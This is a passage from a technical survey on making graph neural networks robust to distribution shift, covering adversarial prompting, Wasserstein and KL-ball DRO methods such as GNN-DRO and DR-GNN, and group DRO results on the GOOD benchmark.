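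Qiu and colleagues justify using energy with a theorem that energy falls as the robust radius grows. The theorem can't hold without further assumptions, because adding the same constant to every class score changes the energy but leaves the predictions, and so the radius, unchanged. Support for E2A therefore has to come from its experiments.

Those experiments used shifted data, including clear cases of structural shift. On synthetic graphs whose size changed between training and testing, accuracy rose from 53.5% with ordinary training to 78.0% with E2A. When the test graphs had different base shapes, such as stars, trees or ladders, it rose from 63.8% to 77.4%. On HIV, a molecular data set with new scaffolds at test time, the area under the ROC curve rose from 69.6% to 73.3%. On unshifted test data, E2A scored within half a point of ordinary training in all three cases. E2A had the best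 score in 12 of 13 tests against 12 other methods.

The experiments show less clearly why the method works. When Qiu and colleagues removed either part of the fine-tuning loss, the model performed worse on shifted data than with ordinary training, so the gain depends on using both parts. They also report that perturbing embeddings directly, without the generator, reduced accuracy on the resized graphs to 28.5%. That comparison may contain an error, because the unshifted results for direct perturbation are almost identical to the shifted results for ordinary training on all three data sets.

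### Adversarial prompts for pre-trained models

A pre-trained GNN first learns general patterns from unlabelled graphs. To adapt it to a new task cheaply, a developer can freeze its weights and train only a prompt, a small set of parameters that modify its inputs or hidden layers. Zhang, Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting*, apply adversarial training to the prompt $P$ alone:

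$$\min_P\ \max_{E_x,\,E_a} L\big(f(X+E_x,\ A+E_a;\ \theta^*, P),\, y\big)$$

The weights $\theta^*$ stay fixed while the attacker perturbs the features by $E_x$ and the edges by $E_a$. The size of the feature changes and the number of edge changes are both limited. Unlike the feature-based methods above, this method includes real edge changes in its uncertainty set.

The inner attack updates the feature and edge perturbations at each step. It moves every feature by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, then clips the total change. For the edges, it works like the PGD attack of Xu and colleagues, but enforces the budget by keeping only the largest values. Zhang and colleagues argue that a prompt on the nodes can counter both kinds of perturbation. This is plausible because, in a single layer, a suitable feature change can cancel the effect of an edge change. But the frozen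 weights prevent the model from learning a new way to combine neighbours, an important source of robustness in the learnable-diffusion models of Gosch and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the molecular data sets BACE and TOX21, attacking the features, the edges or both. Three existing ways of adapting a pre-trained model lost much of their performance under each kind of attack, while the adversarially trained prompts consistently lost little.

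## Optimising over a ball of distributions: GNN-DRO and its relatives

Adversarial training usually limits how far each input can change. Wasserstein DRO instead limits the average change over the training samples, so one sample can move far if the others move little. On graphs, researchers have used Wasserstein DRO mainly to handle uncertainty in node features. DR-GNN, a later method for recommender systems, uses a different kind of ball to vary how much each neighbour counts. There is stronger evidence that it works under natural shift.

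### From distributions to samples

A Wasserstein ball starts from a transport cost $c(x,\xi)$, the price of moving one unit of probability from $x$ to $\xi$. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest total cost of turning one into the other:

$$W_c(P,\hat P)=\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P,\hat P)}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,\xi)\sim\pi}\big[c(x,\xi)\big]$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of transport plans, the joint distributions whose marginals are $P$ and $\hat P$. The ball of radius $\rho$ contains every distribution within distance $\rho$ of the empirical distribution $\hat P$, which puts equal probability on each of the $S$ training samples $x_s$.

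The ball contains infinitely many distributions, so no algorithm can search it directly. Under mild conditions, however, strong duality gives the worst expected loss in another form:

$$\sup_{W_c(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x)] = \inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sup_{\xi}\big[\ell(\xi)-\gamma\,c(x_s,\xi)\big]\Big\}$$

On the right-hand side, each sample moves separately to the point that maximises the loss minus $\gamma$ times the transport cost. All samples share the same $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is too small, the samples move further than the radius $\rho$ allows. At the optimal $\gamma$, the average transport cost normally equals $\rho$.

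As a one-dimensional example of the formula, let the loss be $2x$, the cost $(x-\xi)^2$ and the radius 0.25. The expression $2\xi-\gamma(\xi-x)^2$ is highest at $\xi=x+1/\gamma$, where it equals $2x+1/\gamma$. The worst-case average loss is therefore the original average plus the minimum of $0.25\gamma+1/\gamma$ over $\gamma>0$. The minimum is at $\gamma=2$, so every point moves by 0.5 and the average loss rises by 1.

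With the same cost and a linear loss of slope $a$, the worst case adds $|a|\sqrt{\rho}$ to the expected loss. Minimising the worst-case loss therefore penalises steep slopes, much as ordinary regularisation penalises large weights. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Shallow Convex Neural Networks* (2024) describes training over a Wasserstein ball as a generalisation of regularisation.

### The link to adversarial training

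For a fixed $\gamma$, the dual formula amounts to adversarial training with a penalty in place of a hard limit. Sinha, Namkoong, Volpi and Duchi (2018) turned it into a training method in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. They choose $\gamma$ in advance, perturb each sample by gradient ascent on the penalised loss, and update the weights on the perturbed samples. If the loss is smooth and $\gamma$ is large enough, the penalised loss has a single peak that gradient ascent can find, but this guarantee does not extend to attacks on edges.

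The two approaches still distribute the perturbation differently. Suppose the loss has slope 2 at one sample and is flat at another. Adversarial training with a limit of 0.5 per sample moves the first sample by 0.5, which raises the average loss by 0.5. A ball of radius 0.25 allows the whole perturbation to go to the first sample, which moves by about 0.71 and raises the average loss by about 0.71.

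### GNN-DRO

Sadeghi and colleagues applied this method to GNNs. In their setting, one sample is a full matrix of node features $X_s$, measured on a graph that never changes. The labels $y_s$ cover only some of the nodes, and the GNN has to predict the rest. Training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \inf_{\gamma>\gamma_0}\ \frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\ \sup_{\Xi}\Big\{\ell\big(f_\theta(\Xi,A),y_s\big)+\gamma\big(\rho-\lVert X_s-\Xi\rVert_F^2\big)\Big\},$$

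where $\Xi$ holds the perturbed features, $A$ is the weighted adjacency matrix and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ adds up the squared changes over all nodes and features. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Draw a mini-batch of samples.
2. For each sample, find the features $\Xi$ that maximise the expression in braces, with $\theta$ and $\gamma$ fixed.
3. Hold those features fixed and take a gradient step on $\theta$ and $\gamma$.

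The gradient for $\gamma$ is $\rho$ minus the average transport cost, so $\gamma$ rises when the average cost exceeds the radius $\rho$ and falls when it is below $\rho$.

Step 3 relies on Danskin's theorem. If the inner problem has a unique maximiser, the gradient of the maximum equals the ordinary gradient at that point. Sadeghi and colleagues keep $\gamma$ above a threshold $\gamma_0$ to make the maximiser unique. But a large radius may require $\gamma$ below this threshold, in which case $\gamma$ stays near $\gamma_0$ and the perturbations are smaller than the ball allows.

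The experiment uses ReLU units, and for some ReLU networks no threshold on $\gamma$ is high enough. For example, two ReLU units can compute $|\xi|$. If the loss equals this output, the penalised loss at $x=0$ is $|\xi|-\gamma\xi^2$, which has two equal peaks at $\pm 1/(2\gamma)$ for every $\gamma>0$. The algorithm can still run, but the theorem does not justify it at such points.

The original paper does not use the name GNN-DRO. *Out-Of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey, refers to the method by its inventors' names. The name GNN-DRO appears in another survey, *Safety in Graph Machine Learning* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which wrongly describes the task as node classification, although the original paper's only experiment is a regression. *Out of Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (2025), the journal version of the 2022 survey, also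 uses the name but correctly lists the method under "node-level tasks".

### The voltage experiment

Sadeghi and colleagues tested the method on a standard model of a power network with 118 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. The GNN had to estimate the voltage amplitude at every bus from noisy measurements of the active and reactive power entering the network there. They took real consumption data from a 2012 forecasting competition and solved the power-flow equations to obtain 1,000 pairs of measurements and true voltages. They used 800 pairs for training and the other 200 for testing.

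In the first test, the measurements had only their original small noise. In the second, Sadeghi and colleagues perturbed the test inputs to produce the worst expected loss within a ball of radius 10. They report that their GNN outperformed the alternatives in both tests. As evidence, they show voltage curves for two buses per test, but no error averaged over the network. If each bus has two features, a radius of 10 allows a root-mean-square change of about 0.21 per feature. They do not give the scale of the inputs, so it is hard to judge whether this is large.

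The comparison does not isolate the effect of DRO, because none of the three listed baselines is a GNN with ordinary training. Two are plain feed-forward networks, with six and eight layers, and the third is a prox-linear network, which turns the steps of an optimisation algorithm into layers. The robust GNN also did better on unperturbed inputs, so its use of the graph probably explains at least part of its lead. A fair comparison would train the same GNN by ERM and test it on the same perturbed inputs.

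The experiment also does not test robustness to structural shift, because the ball covers only changes to the features. A line failure, for example, would remove an edge from the power network, and the ball would not include the resulting graph at any radius.

### DR-GNN: a ball around each node's neighbours

*Distributionally Robust Graph-based Recommendation System* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes the connections themselves in the uncertainty set. The graph's nodes are users and items, and an edge joins each user to every item they have interacted with. The method starts from LightGCN, a common recommender GNN that learns one embedding per node. Its layers have no weights or non-linear functions, and each one only multiplies the embedding matrix $E$ by the normalised adjacency matrix $\tilde A$.

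DRO needs an expected loss, and a matrix multiplication does not obviously contain one. Wang and colleagues find one by treating the layer as a step of gradient descent on a smoothness penalty:

$$\frac12\sum_u\sum_{v\in N(u)}\Big\lVert\frac{e_u}{\sqrt{d_u}}-\frac{e_v}{\sqrt{d_v}}\Big\rVert^2$$

Here $e_u$ is the embedding of node $u$ and $d_u$ is its degree. The gradient of the penalty is $2E-2\tilde AE$, so a step with learning rate ½ turns $E$ into exactly $\tilde AE$. Expanding the squares gives each node $u$ the term

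$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim P_u}\big[\lVert e_u\rVert^2+d_u\,g(u,v)\big],\qquad g(u,v)=-\frac{e_u^\top e_v}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}},$$

where $P_u$ is the uniform distribution over the node's neighbours. This is an expected loss over neighbours, and DRO can replace $P_u$ with the worst distribution near it.

DR-GNN measures nearness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{P_u(v)}$, instead of a transport cost. The worst distribution then has a closed form:

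$$P_u^*(v)=\frac{\exp\big(g(u,v)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{w\in N(u)}\exp\big(g(u,w)/\alpha\big)}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ replaces the radius, and a smaller $\alpha$ means a larger ball. DR-GNN multiplies each edge's usual weight by $d_uP_u^*(v)$ and otherwise leaves the layer unchanged, so it needs no inner attack.

If a user has three items with $g$ values of −0.6, −0.3 and 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the worst distribution gives the items shares of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 instead of a third each. The item least similar to the user gets twice its usual weight, and the most similar item gets about a quarter of its usual weight. GNNGuard, described earlier as a defence against attacks, does the opposite by filtering out edges between dissimilar nodes. Training for a shift in preferences and defending against false edges can thus require opposite treatment of the same edge.

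Among items with the same positive $e_u^\top e_v$, the formula gives more weight to the more popular one, because dividing by $\sqrt{d_v}$ brings $g$ closer to zero. It therefore doesn't directly reduce the influence of popular items, although popularity shift is one of its main targets. A popular item gets less weight than a less popular one only if the user's embedding is much better aligned with it. Wang and colleagues expect this excessive alignment when popular items dominate the training data.

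### Users with few items

Distributions in a KL ball can only reweight existing neighbours, because putting any probability on an item outside the neighbourhood makes the divergence infinite. The ball is therefore narrow for users with few items, and for a user with one item it contains only the original distribution.

DR-GNN widens the ball by adding edges. For each node, it draws a random set of candidates and picks the most similar one, which has the lowest $g$. It then mixes this neighbour into $P_u$ with a small weight before computing the worst case. Choosing the most similar candidate goes against the worst-case principle, but Wang and colleagues argue that a user is more likely to enjoy such an item.

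DR-GNN also has a proven bound on its smoothness penalty. If the neighbour distribution at test time lies within the KL ball, then with high probability the penalty under that distribution is at most the worst-case penalty that DR-GNN estimates, plus an error term. The bound does not cover the quality of the recommendations. Its assumption is also hard to meet, because recommenders are normally tested on items the user did not interact with in training. A KL ball around the training neighbours excludes all of those items, and edge addition brings in only a few.

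### Results under popularity, time and exposure shift

The motivation for DR-GNN was that GNNs lose much of their advantage under shift. On two data sets, LightGCN beat a simpler method without a graph by 40.1% and 7.0% on ordinary test data, but only by 13.6% and 2.8% on shifted data. Wang and colleagues compared DR-GNN with LightGCN and seven other methods under three kinds of shift. In popularity shift, item popularity differs between training and test. In temporal shift, the test interactions come later. In exposure shift, the training data reflect what users happened to see, while the test data do not. The table gives NDCG, a ranking score that is higher when relevant items appear near the top of the list.

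| Data set | Shift | LightGCN | Best of seven others | DR-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | popularity | 0.0369 | 0.0399 | 0.0517 |
| Douban | popularity | 0.0792 | 0.0892 | 0.1044 |
| Amazon-Book | popularity | 0.0227 | 0.0253 | 0.0327 |
| Yelp2018 | popularity | 0.0136 | 0.0145 | 0.0193 |
| MovieLens-1M | temporal | 0.2041 | 0.2362 | 0.2330 |
| Food | temporal | 0.0429 | 0.0436 | 0.0440 |
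| Coat | exposure | 0.0802 | 0.0847 | 0.0874 |
| Yahoo | exposure | 0.0736 | 0.0816 | 0.0774 |

DR-GNN improved on LightGCN by 32% to 44% under popularity shift. On the four data sets with other shifts, it improved by 3% to 14%, and another method scored highest on two of the four.

This experiment, unlike the voltage one, separates the effect of DRO from the rest of the method. On Gowalla, edge addition alone raised NDCG from 0.0369 to 0.0391, and DRO alone raised it to 0.0494. On Yelp2018, edge addition alone raised it from 0.0136 to 0.0161, and DRO alone raised it to 0.0182. On both datasets, DRO alone gave more than four-fifths of the full method's gain.

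NDCG fell when $\alpha$ was too high or too low. Wang and colleagues found that the best value was lower on data sets where item frequencies differed more between training and test. This agrees with the theory, but a developer who doesn't know the future item frequencies can't use the finding to set $\alpha$.

### Noise and a diffusion-based successor

DR-GNN gives extra weight to dissimilar neighbours, and accidental clicks and false records often look like dissimilar neighbours. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Graph Out-of-Distribution Recommendation via Diffusion Model*, argue that DRO-based recommenders therefore learn too much from noise. When noise made up more than 20% of the Yelp2018 data, LightGCN with a basic form of DRO did worse than plain LightGCN. DR-GNN did better there, which they attribute to the edges it adds. But when they replaced up to 25%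 of the edges in four data sets with false ones, DR-GNN's performance fell more than LightGCN's.

Their method, DRGO, first tries to remove the noise. An autoencoder turns the graph into embeddings, and a diffusion model adds random noise to them and learns to remove it. DRGO then clusters the users by their cleaned embeddings and trains against the worst-case weighting of the clusters, so its uncertainty set resembles the group mixtures of group DRO.

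Two further parts control how extreme this weighting can be. The first is a limit based on the Sinkhorn distance, a smoothed version of the Wasserstein distance that stays finite when two distributions don't overlap. Its reference point is the embeddings of the 10% of nodes that lie on the most shortest paths. The second part is an entropy term that favours even weights. If cluster $i$ has loss $L_i$ and weight $w_i$, the weights maximise

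$$\sum_i w_iL_i-\beta\sum_i w_i\log w_i.$$

Without the Sinkhorn limit, the solution is $w_i\propto\exp(L_i/\beta)$, the same form as DR-GNN's neighbour weights. The entropy term is a KL penalty for moving away from equal weights. This penalty compares weights on the same clusters, so it avoids the problem Zhao and colleagues raise, that KL balls fail when training and test data don't overlap.

The table gives NDCG for the first 20 recommendations. Each row uses a different test set, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

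| Data set | Test data | LightGCN | DR-GNN | DRGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | temporal shift | 0.0242 | 0.0279 | 0.0310 |
| KuaiRec | exposure shift | 0.4268 | 0.4556 | 0.6367 |
| Yelp2018 | popularity shift | 0.0016 | 0.0041 | 0.0068 |
| Food | unshifted | 0.0240 | 0.0291 | 0.0323 |
| KuaiRec | unshifted | 0.0210 | 0.0147 | 0.0683 |
| Yelp2018 | unshifted | 0.0807 | 0.0911 | 0.1106 |

These results support the claim that DR-GNN helps under shift, since it beat LightGCN on all three shifted data sets. On KuaiRec without shift, it scored 30% lower than LightGCN. The Yelp2018 scores under popularity shift are far lower than in the original DR-GNN experiments, where LightGCN reached 0.0136, so the two papers must have prepared or scored the data differently.

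It is less clear how much of DRGO's advantage comes from DRO. Zhao and colleagues removed the diffusion model, the entropy term and the user and item features in turn, but not the worst-case weighting. On Food, removing the diffusion model lowered NDCG to 0.0213, below LightGCN's. The best indirect evidence comes from varying the number of clusters. Performance on Food and Yelp2018 improved from one cluster, where there is nothing to reweight, to five, and then declined. DRGO also uses information that LightGCN doesn't, such as users' ages and item categories, but removing it reduced the score only moderately.

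### Learning the graph from uncertain signals

A separate line of work has a similar name but a different aim. It uses Wasserstein DRO to estimate the graph itself from signals, where a signal is one number per node, such as the activity of each region of a brain. The usual assumption is that connected nodes have similar values. The method therefore looks for edge weights $w_{uv}$ that keep

$$\sum_{u<v}w_{uv}(x_u-x_v)^2$$

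small across the observed signals, with further terms or constraints to rule out an empty graph. With few or noisy signals, chance similarities can produce false edges.

*Robust Graph Learning Under Wasserstein Uncertainty* (2021) finds the graph with the best worst-case fit over an uncertainty set of signal distributions. Wang and colleagues list it among applications of DRO to GNNs, but it outputs a graph, not a trained GNN.

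In *Multi-Source Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Graph Learning*, Peng, Xia and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to signals from several sources, such as brain scans from different hospitals. They centred the ball on the sources' Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution with the lowest weighted total distance to them. Suppose two sources have normal distributions with variance 1 and means of −1 and 1. Pooling their data gives a variance of 2, because it adds the difference between sources to the variation within each. The barycentre has mean 0 and keeps the variance of 1.

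By duality, the worst case over the ball becomes a penalty on the size of the entries in the graph's Laplacian, the matrix that holds its edge weights. Peng and colleagues report that their method recovered graphs more accurately than seven baselines on synthetic data and on scans from the multi-site ABIDE I collection. The gains were largest when the target site had few samples.

A more accurate graph may help a GNN that later uses it. But the ball covers errors in estimating one graph, so training on the result does not prepare the GNN for a different graph at test time.

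### What a ball over whole graphs would need

For a Wasserstein ball to contain structural shift, its transport cost has to measure the distance between graphs. The simplest choice is the number of edge changes. With a single training graph $A$, duality then gives

$$\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\max_{A'}\big[\ell(f_\theta(A',X),y)-\gamma\cdot\#\text{changes}(A,A')\big]\Big\}.$$

This is adversarial training on edges with a penalty for each change. The ball contains every distribution over graphs in which the expected number of changes is at most $\rho$. Xu and colleagues' PGD attack has almost the same limit, since its flip probabilities can sum to at most the budget. The ball also permits rare, large changes. With $\rho = 5$, it includes a distribution that leaves the graph unchanged with probability 0.9 and changes 50 edges with probability 0.1.

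Counting edge changes requires both graphs to have the same nodes, so it can't handle a change of size or two unrelated networks. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance can. It matches the nodes of two graphs so that pairs keep their distances as far as possible:

$$\min_\pi\ \sum_{i,k}\sum_{j,l}\big(D_{ik}-D'_{jl}\big)^2\,\pi_{ij}\,\pi_{kl}$$

Here $D_{ik}$ is the distance between nodes $i$ and $k$ in the first graph, for example the number of steps between them, and $D'_{jl}$ is the distance between nodes $j$ and $l$ in the second. The plan $\pi_{ij}$ gives the share of node $i$ matched to node $j$. Renaming the nodes of either graph doesn't change the value of this measure.

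*Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) develops DRO over a Gromov–Wasserstein ball. Computing the distance is NP-hard in general, so the method solves a relaxed problem that gives an upper bound on the worst case. The relaxed problem still takes a lot of computation. For two graphs of 100 nodes, the coupling $\pi$ has 10,000 entries, and a relaxation that represents every product of two entries needs a matrix with 100 million entries.

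Comparing representations takes less computation than comparing graphs. According to *Uncertainty Quantification on Graph Learning* (2024), DRO methods for GNNs measure the distance between distributions of node representations, graph representations or labels. But a ball defined on representations depends on the encoder. If the encoder maps two different graphs to the same vector, the distance between them is zero, and training can't prepare the model for the difference.

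The ball also needs a meaningful centre, which requires more than one observed graph. A collection of molecules gives some idea of how graphs vary and how large the radius should be, but a single citation network does not. A radius large enough for the homophily shift in the two-community experiment, about 1,250 edge changes, would also allow any other set of 1,250 changes, including ones far more harmful than the natural shift.

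When there is only one graph, a method can treat the graph's nodes as the samples, as DR-GNN does with neighbours. *Topology-Aware Dynamic Reweighting for Distribution Shifts on Graph* adjusts the weights of training nodes by gradient flow in a geometric Wasserstein space, where the distance between distributions depends on the connections between samples. Reweighting can emphasise kinds of neighbourhood that are rare in the training graph but can't add missing ones.

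In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, Wen and Yang (2026) search over the parameters of a diffusion model for the distribution with the highest loss that is still consistent with the training data. Their uncertainty set can include samples unlike any in the training set. They did not apply the method to graphs, which would require a generator of realistic graphs and enough examples to train it.

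## Group distributionally robust optimisation on graphs

Group DRO avoids having to measure distances between graphs, because it only reweights groups within the training data. In the standard graph benchmarks, the test data usually fall outside the training groups, and group DRO has scored about the same as ordinary training on these benchmarks.

### The objective and the algorithm

The usual form of the method comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They assume that every training example belongs to one of $m$ known groups. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on group $g$, and the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1, the objective is

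$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta).$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. The model needs the group labels only during training, so it can make predictions for examples whose group is unknown.

The algorithm alternates between the weights and the model. It raises the weight of each group according to its current loss, rescales the weights so that they sum to 1, and then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss:

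$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta)$$

$\eta$ is the step size for the group weights and $\tau$ is the learning rate. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 each, their losses are 0.4 and 1.2, and $\eta$ is 0.5. The update multiplies the first weight by $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ and the second by $e^{0.6} \approx 1.82$. After rescaling, the weights are about 0.40 and 0.60. The next gradient step lowers the weighted loss, which is about 0.88, instead of the plain average, which is 0.8.

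The weight updates accumulate over training. If the losses in the example stayed the same, the second group would have 88% of the weight after five updates and 98% after ten. If the losses became equal, the weights would stop changing but would not return to 0.5. A group whose loss can't fall, for example because its labels are wrong, will therefore end up with most of the weight.

An earlier algorithm picked the group with the highest average loss at each iteration. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. The gradual update avoids abrupt jumps between groups and changes the run time by less than 5%.

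### Why group DRO needs strong regularisation

A large neural network can fit its training data almost perfectly. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so the group weights hardly change and the model has little loss left to reduce. It can still do badly on test data from a small group, because it has memorised the group's few training examples without learning a rule that generalises.

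Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this on images and text. In one data set, Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a model can use the background as a shortcut. Each group is a combination of bird type and background type, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 training images. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

| Data set | Training | Standard regularisation | Strong weight penalty | Early stopping |
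|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 60.0% | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Waterbirds | group DRO | 76.9% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| CelebA (faces) | ERM | 41.1% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| CelebA (faces) | group DRO | 41.1% | 86.7% | 88.3% |

With standard regularisation, group DRO made no difference on CelebA but helped on Waterbirds. A weight penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual size, or stopping after one epoch, kept the models from fitting all the training data. Models trained with ERM then did well on average but lost accuracy on the rare groups, while those trained with group DRO stayed accurate on these groups. Average accuracy remained above 91% in every case.

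Small groups overfit more, so a further correction adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. With $C=2$, a group of 8 examples gets an extra 0.71 and a group of 800 gets 0.07. The correction raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

Some of group DRO's benefit comes from giving small groups more weight. When Sagawa and colleagues sampled all groups equally often, with no worst-case step, worst-group accuracy reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On a text data set, equal sampling scored 64.8%, below both ERM's 66.4% and group DRO's 77.7%. A test of group DRO on graphs should therefore include equal sampling as a baseline.

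### Choosing the groups on a graph

Developers usually group graph data by the property they expect to change. For degree shift, they can divide nodes into degree ranges, and for size shift, they can divide graphs into size ranges. They can also group molecules by scaffold and papers by publication year.

Local homophily gives groups much like those in Waterbirds, with a node's neighbours acting as the background. On a homophilic graph, the neighbours' most common label usually matches the node's own, but at some nodes it doesn't. Grouping nodes by both their own label and their neighbours' most common label separates these mismatched nodes from the rest. Training on these groups would penalise a model that copies the neighbours' most common label.

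This grouping needs labels for the neighbours as well as for the node. With 20 labelled nodes per class, as in many citation benchmarks, most neighbours are unlabelled. Predicted labels could fill the gaps, but a GNN's predictions are least reliable where neighbouring nodes have different labels, so errors would concentrate in the groups that matter most.

The number of groups also involves a trade-off. Broad groups can hide a minority's high loss behind a good average, while narrow groups leave few examples to estimate each group's loss. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved a bound on the algorithm's error that grows slightly faster than the number of groups and shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of steps. Doubling the number of groups therefore requires more than four times as many steps for the same guarantee.

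The groups need not be exact for group DRO to outperform ERM. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the correct attribute with a related one and added four irrelevant ones, which produced 64 groups instead of four. Group DRO trained on these 64 groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% when trained on the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

### When nodes of different groups are neighbours

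In graph-level prediction, each graph is a separate example, so group DRO applies without changes. In node-level prediction, the groups share inputs. If nodes are grouped by degree, for example, the loss of a low-degree node depends on the features of its neighbours, some of which may be high-degree nodes.

Reweighting groups of nodes cannot produce neighbourhoods that are missing from the training graph. If that graph consists of a hub and nine nodes linked only to it, the nine form a degree-1 group and the hub belongs to a high-degree group. Increasing the weight of the degree-1 group makes the nine losses count for more, but all nine predictions still depend on the same hub. In a test graph of isolated pairs, every node also has degree 1, but its only neighbour is another degree-1 node, which never occurs in the training graph.

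Group DRO on nodes covers changes in how often each kind of node occurs while neighbourhoods stay the same. But a real change in the degree distribution usually alters the neighbourhoods too.

Shared neighbours also make a group's loss a less reliable estimate. If the hub's features are misleading, all nine predictions may be wrong together, so the nine nodes carry less information than nine independent examples. The correction $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ still counts all nine, so it is likely to be too small.

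### The GOOD benchmark

*GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022) is the most systematic test of group DRO on graphs. It has 11 data sets, six for graph-level and five for node-level prediction. For each data set, it uses one or two properties that should not determine the label, such as degree, size, scaffold or publication year, giving 17 combinations of data set and property. Each combination has a random split without shift, a covariate split and a concept split, so 34 of the 51 splits are shifted.

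In a covariate split, the training and test data cover different values of the property. For the real-world data sets, Gui and colleagues sort the examples by it and assign separate ranges to training, validation and testing. In a concept split, the values overlap but their correlation with the labels changes. For example, nodes in a given degree range might mostly have one set of labels in training and another in testing.

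The training data are also divided into environments, which group DRO uses as its groups. In a covariate split, each environment covers a narrower range of the same property. In a concept split, each environment is a subset in which the property correlates with the labels to a slightly different degree.

Gui and colleagues compared ERM with nine methods designed for shifted data. The nine include group DRO; VREx, which penalises differences in loss between environments; Deep Coral, which aligns the features of different environments; and Mixup, which trains on blends of examples. They ran eight of the ten methods on the graph-level tasks and nine on the node-level tasks. For the main results, they selected each model using a validation set that is itself shifted, which provides some information about the kind of shift to expect.

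ERM did worse on the shifted test data in all 34 splits, but by very different amounts. On GOOD-Arxiv, which uses the arXiv citation graph, accuracy fell by 1.6 points in the covariate split by publication year and by 18.6 points in the covariate split by degree. The table shows the splits by degree, by size and by base graph. Scores are accuracy, except for the molecular data set HIV, where they are the area under the ROC curve.

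| Data set and property | Shift | ERM, unshifted test | ERM, shifted test | Group DRO, shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD-Arxiv, degree | covariate | 77.47% | 58.91% | 59.08% |
| GOOD-Arxiv, degree | concept | 75.27% | 62.99% | 62.88% |
| GOOD-Cora, degree | covariate | 72.27% | 56.30% | 56.29% |
| GOOD-Cora, degree | concept | 68.71% | 60.54% | 60.65% |
| GOOD-Motif, size | covariate | 92.28% | 51.74% | 51.95% |
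| GOOD-Motif, size | concept | 91.73% | 70.75% | 69.98% |
| GOOD-Motif, base graph | covariate | 92.60% | 68.66% | 68.24% |
| GOOD-Motif, base graph | concept | 92.02% | 81.44% | 81.43% |
| GOOD-HIV, size | covariate | 83.72% | 59.94% | 58.98% |
| GOOD-HIV, size | concept | 88.05% | 63.26% | 61.37% |

GOOD-Motif is a synthetic dataset. Each graph joins a small motif (a house, a cycle or a crane) to a larger base graph, and only the motif determines the label. In the covariate size split, the base graphs in the test set are larger than any in the training set, and accuracy falls by 40 points even though the motifs are the same.

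The gaps on the degree splits probably overstate the damage from the shift. The training range appears to contain the high-degree nodes, since ERM does better there (77.5% on GOOD-Arxiv) than on a random split (73.0%). Low-degree nodes are harder to classify even without a shift, because they have fewer neighbours to average over. Separating the two effects would require another model, trained and tested on low-degree nodes.

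### How much group DRO gained

Group DRO had the best score on 8 of the 34 shifted splits, more than any other method. If all the methods were equally good, each would lead on about four. But group DRO beat ERM by less than half a point on five of those eight. The clearest gains, both on concept splits, were 2.95 points on a network of Twitch users, where the property was language, and 1.31 points on HIV, where the property was the scaffold.

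Group DRO beat ERM on 22 of the 34 splits and did worse on the other 12. On the 30 splits scored in percentages, it gained 0.13 points on average, and the two methods differed by less than one point on 24 of them. It beat ERM on three of the ten splits in the table above, by at most 0.21 points.

Some of these differences are also smaller than the variation between runs. On the covariate size split of GOOD-Motif, group DRO led by 0.21 points, but its standard deviation was 2.80. The 0.17-point gain on GOOD-Arxiv, where the standard deviations were about 0.2, could be real but has little practical value.

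The choice of validation data sometimes mattered much more than the training method. In the concept size split of HIV, an ERM model chosen on unshifted validation data scored 44.75% on the shifted test, worse than the 50% expected from random guesses. A model chosen on shifted validation data scored 63.26%. Switching from ERM to group DRO raised the first score by 0.7 points and lowered the second by 1.9.

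### Test data outside the training groups

The gains are small mainly because group DRO covers only mixtures of its training groups. If every training node has at least five neighbours, no mixture contains nodes with fewer, so a test set of nodes with one neighbour lies outside the uncertainty set.

Training for the worst group may still help if the shift continues in the same direction. The two-class formula of Bao and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose the training nodes have homophily 0.8, most have degree 10 and a few have degree 5. The best weight on the neighbours' average is 6 for degree 10 and 3 for degree 5. ERM will choose a value near 6, while group DRO will choose 3, because the degree-5 nodes are always the less accurate group. On test nodes of degree 1, a weight of 6 gives 78% accuracy and 3 gives 81%. The best weight, 0.6, would give 88%, but it can't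 be identified from the training data.

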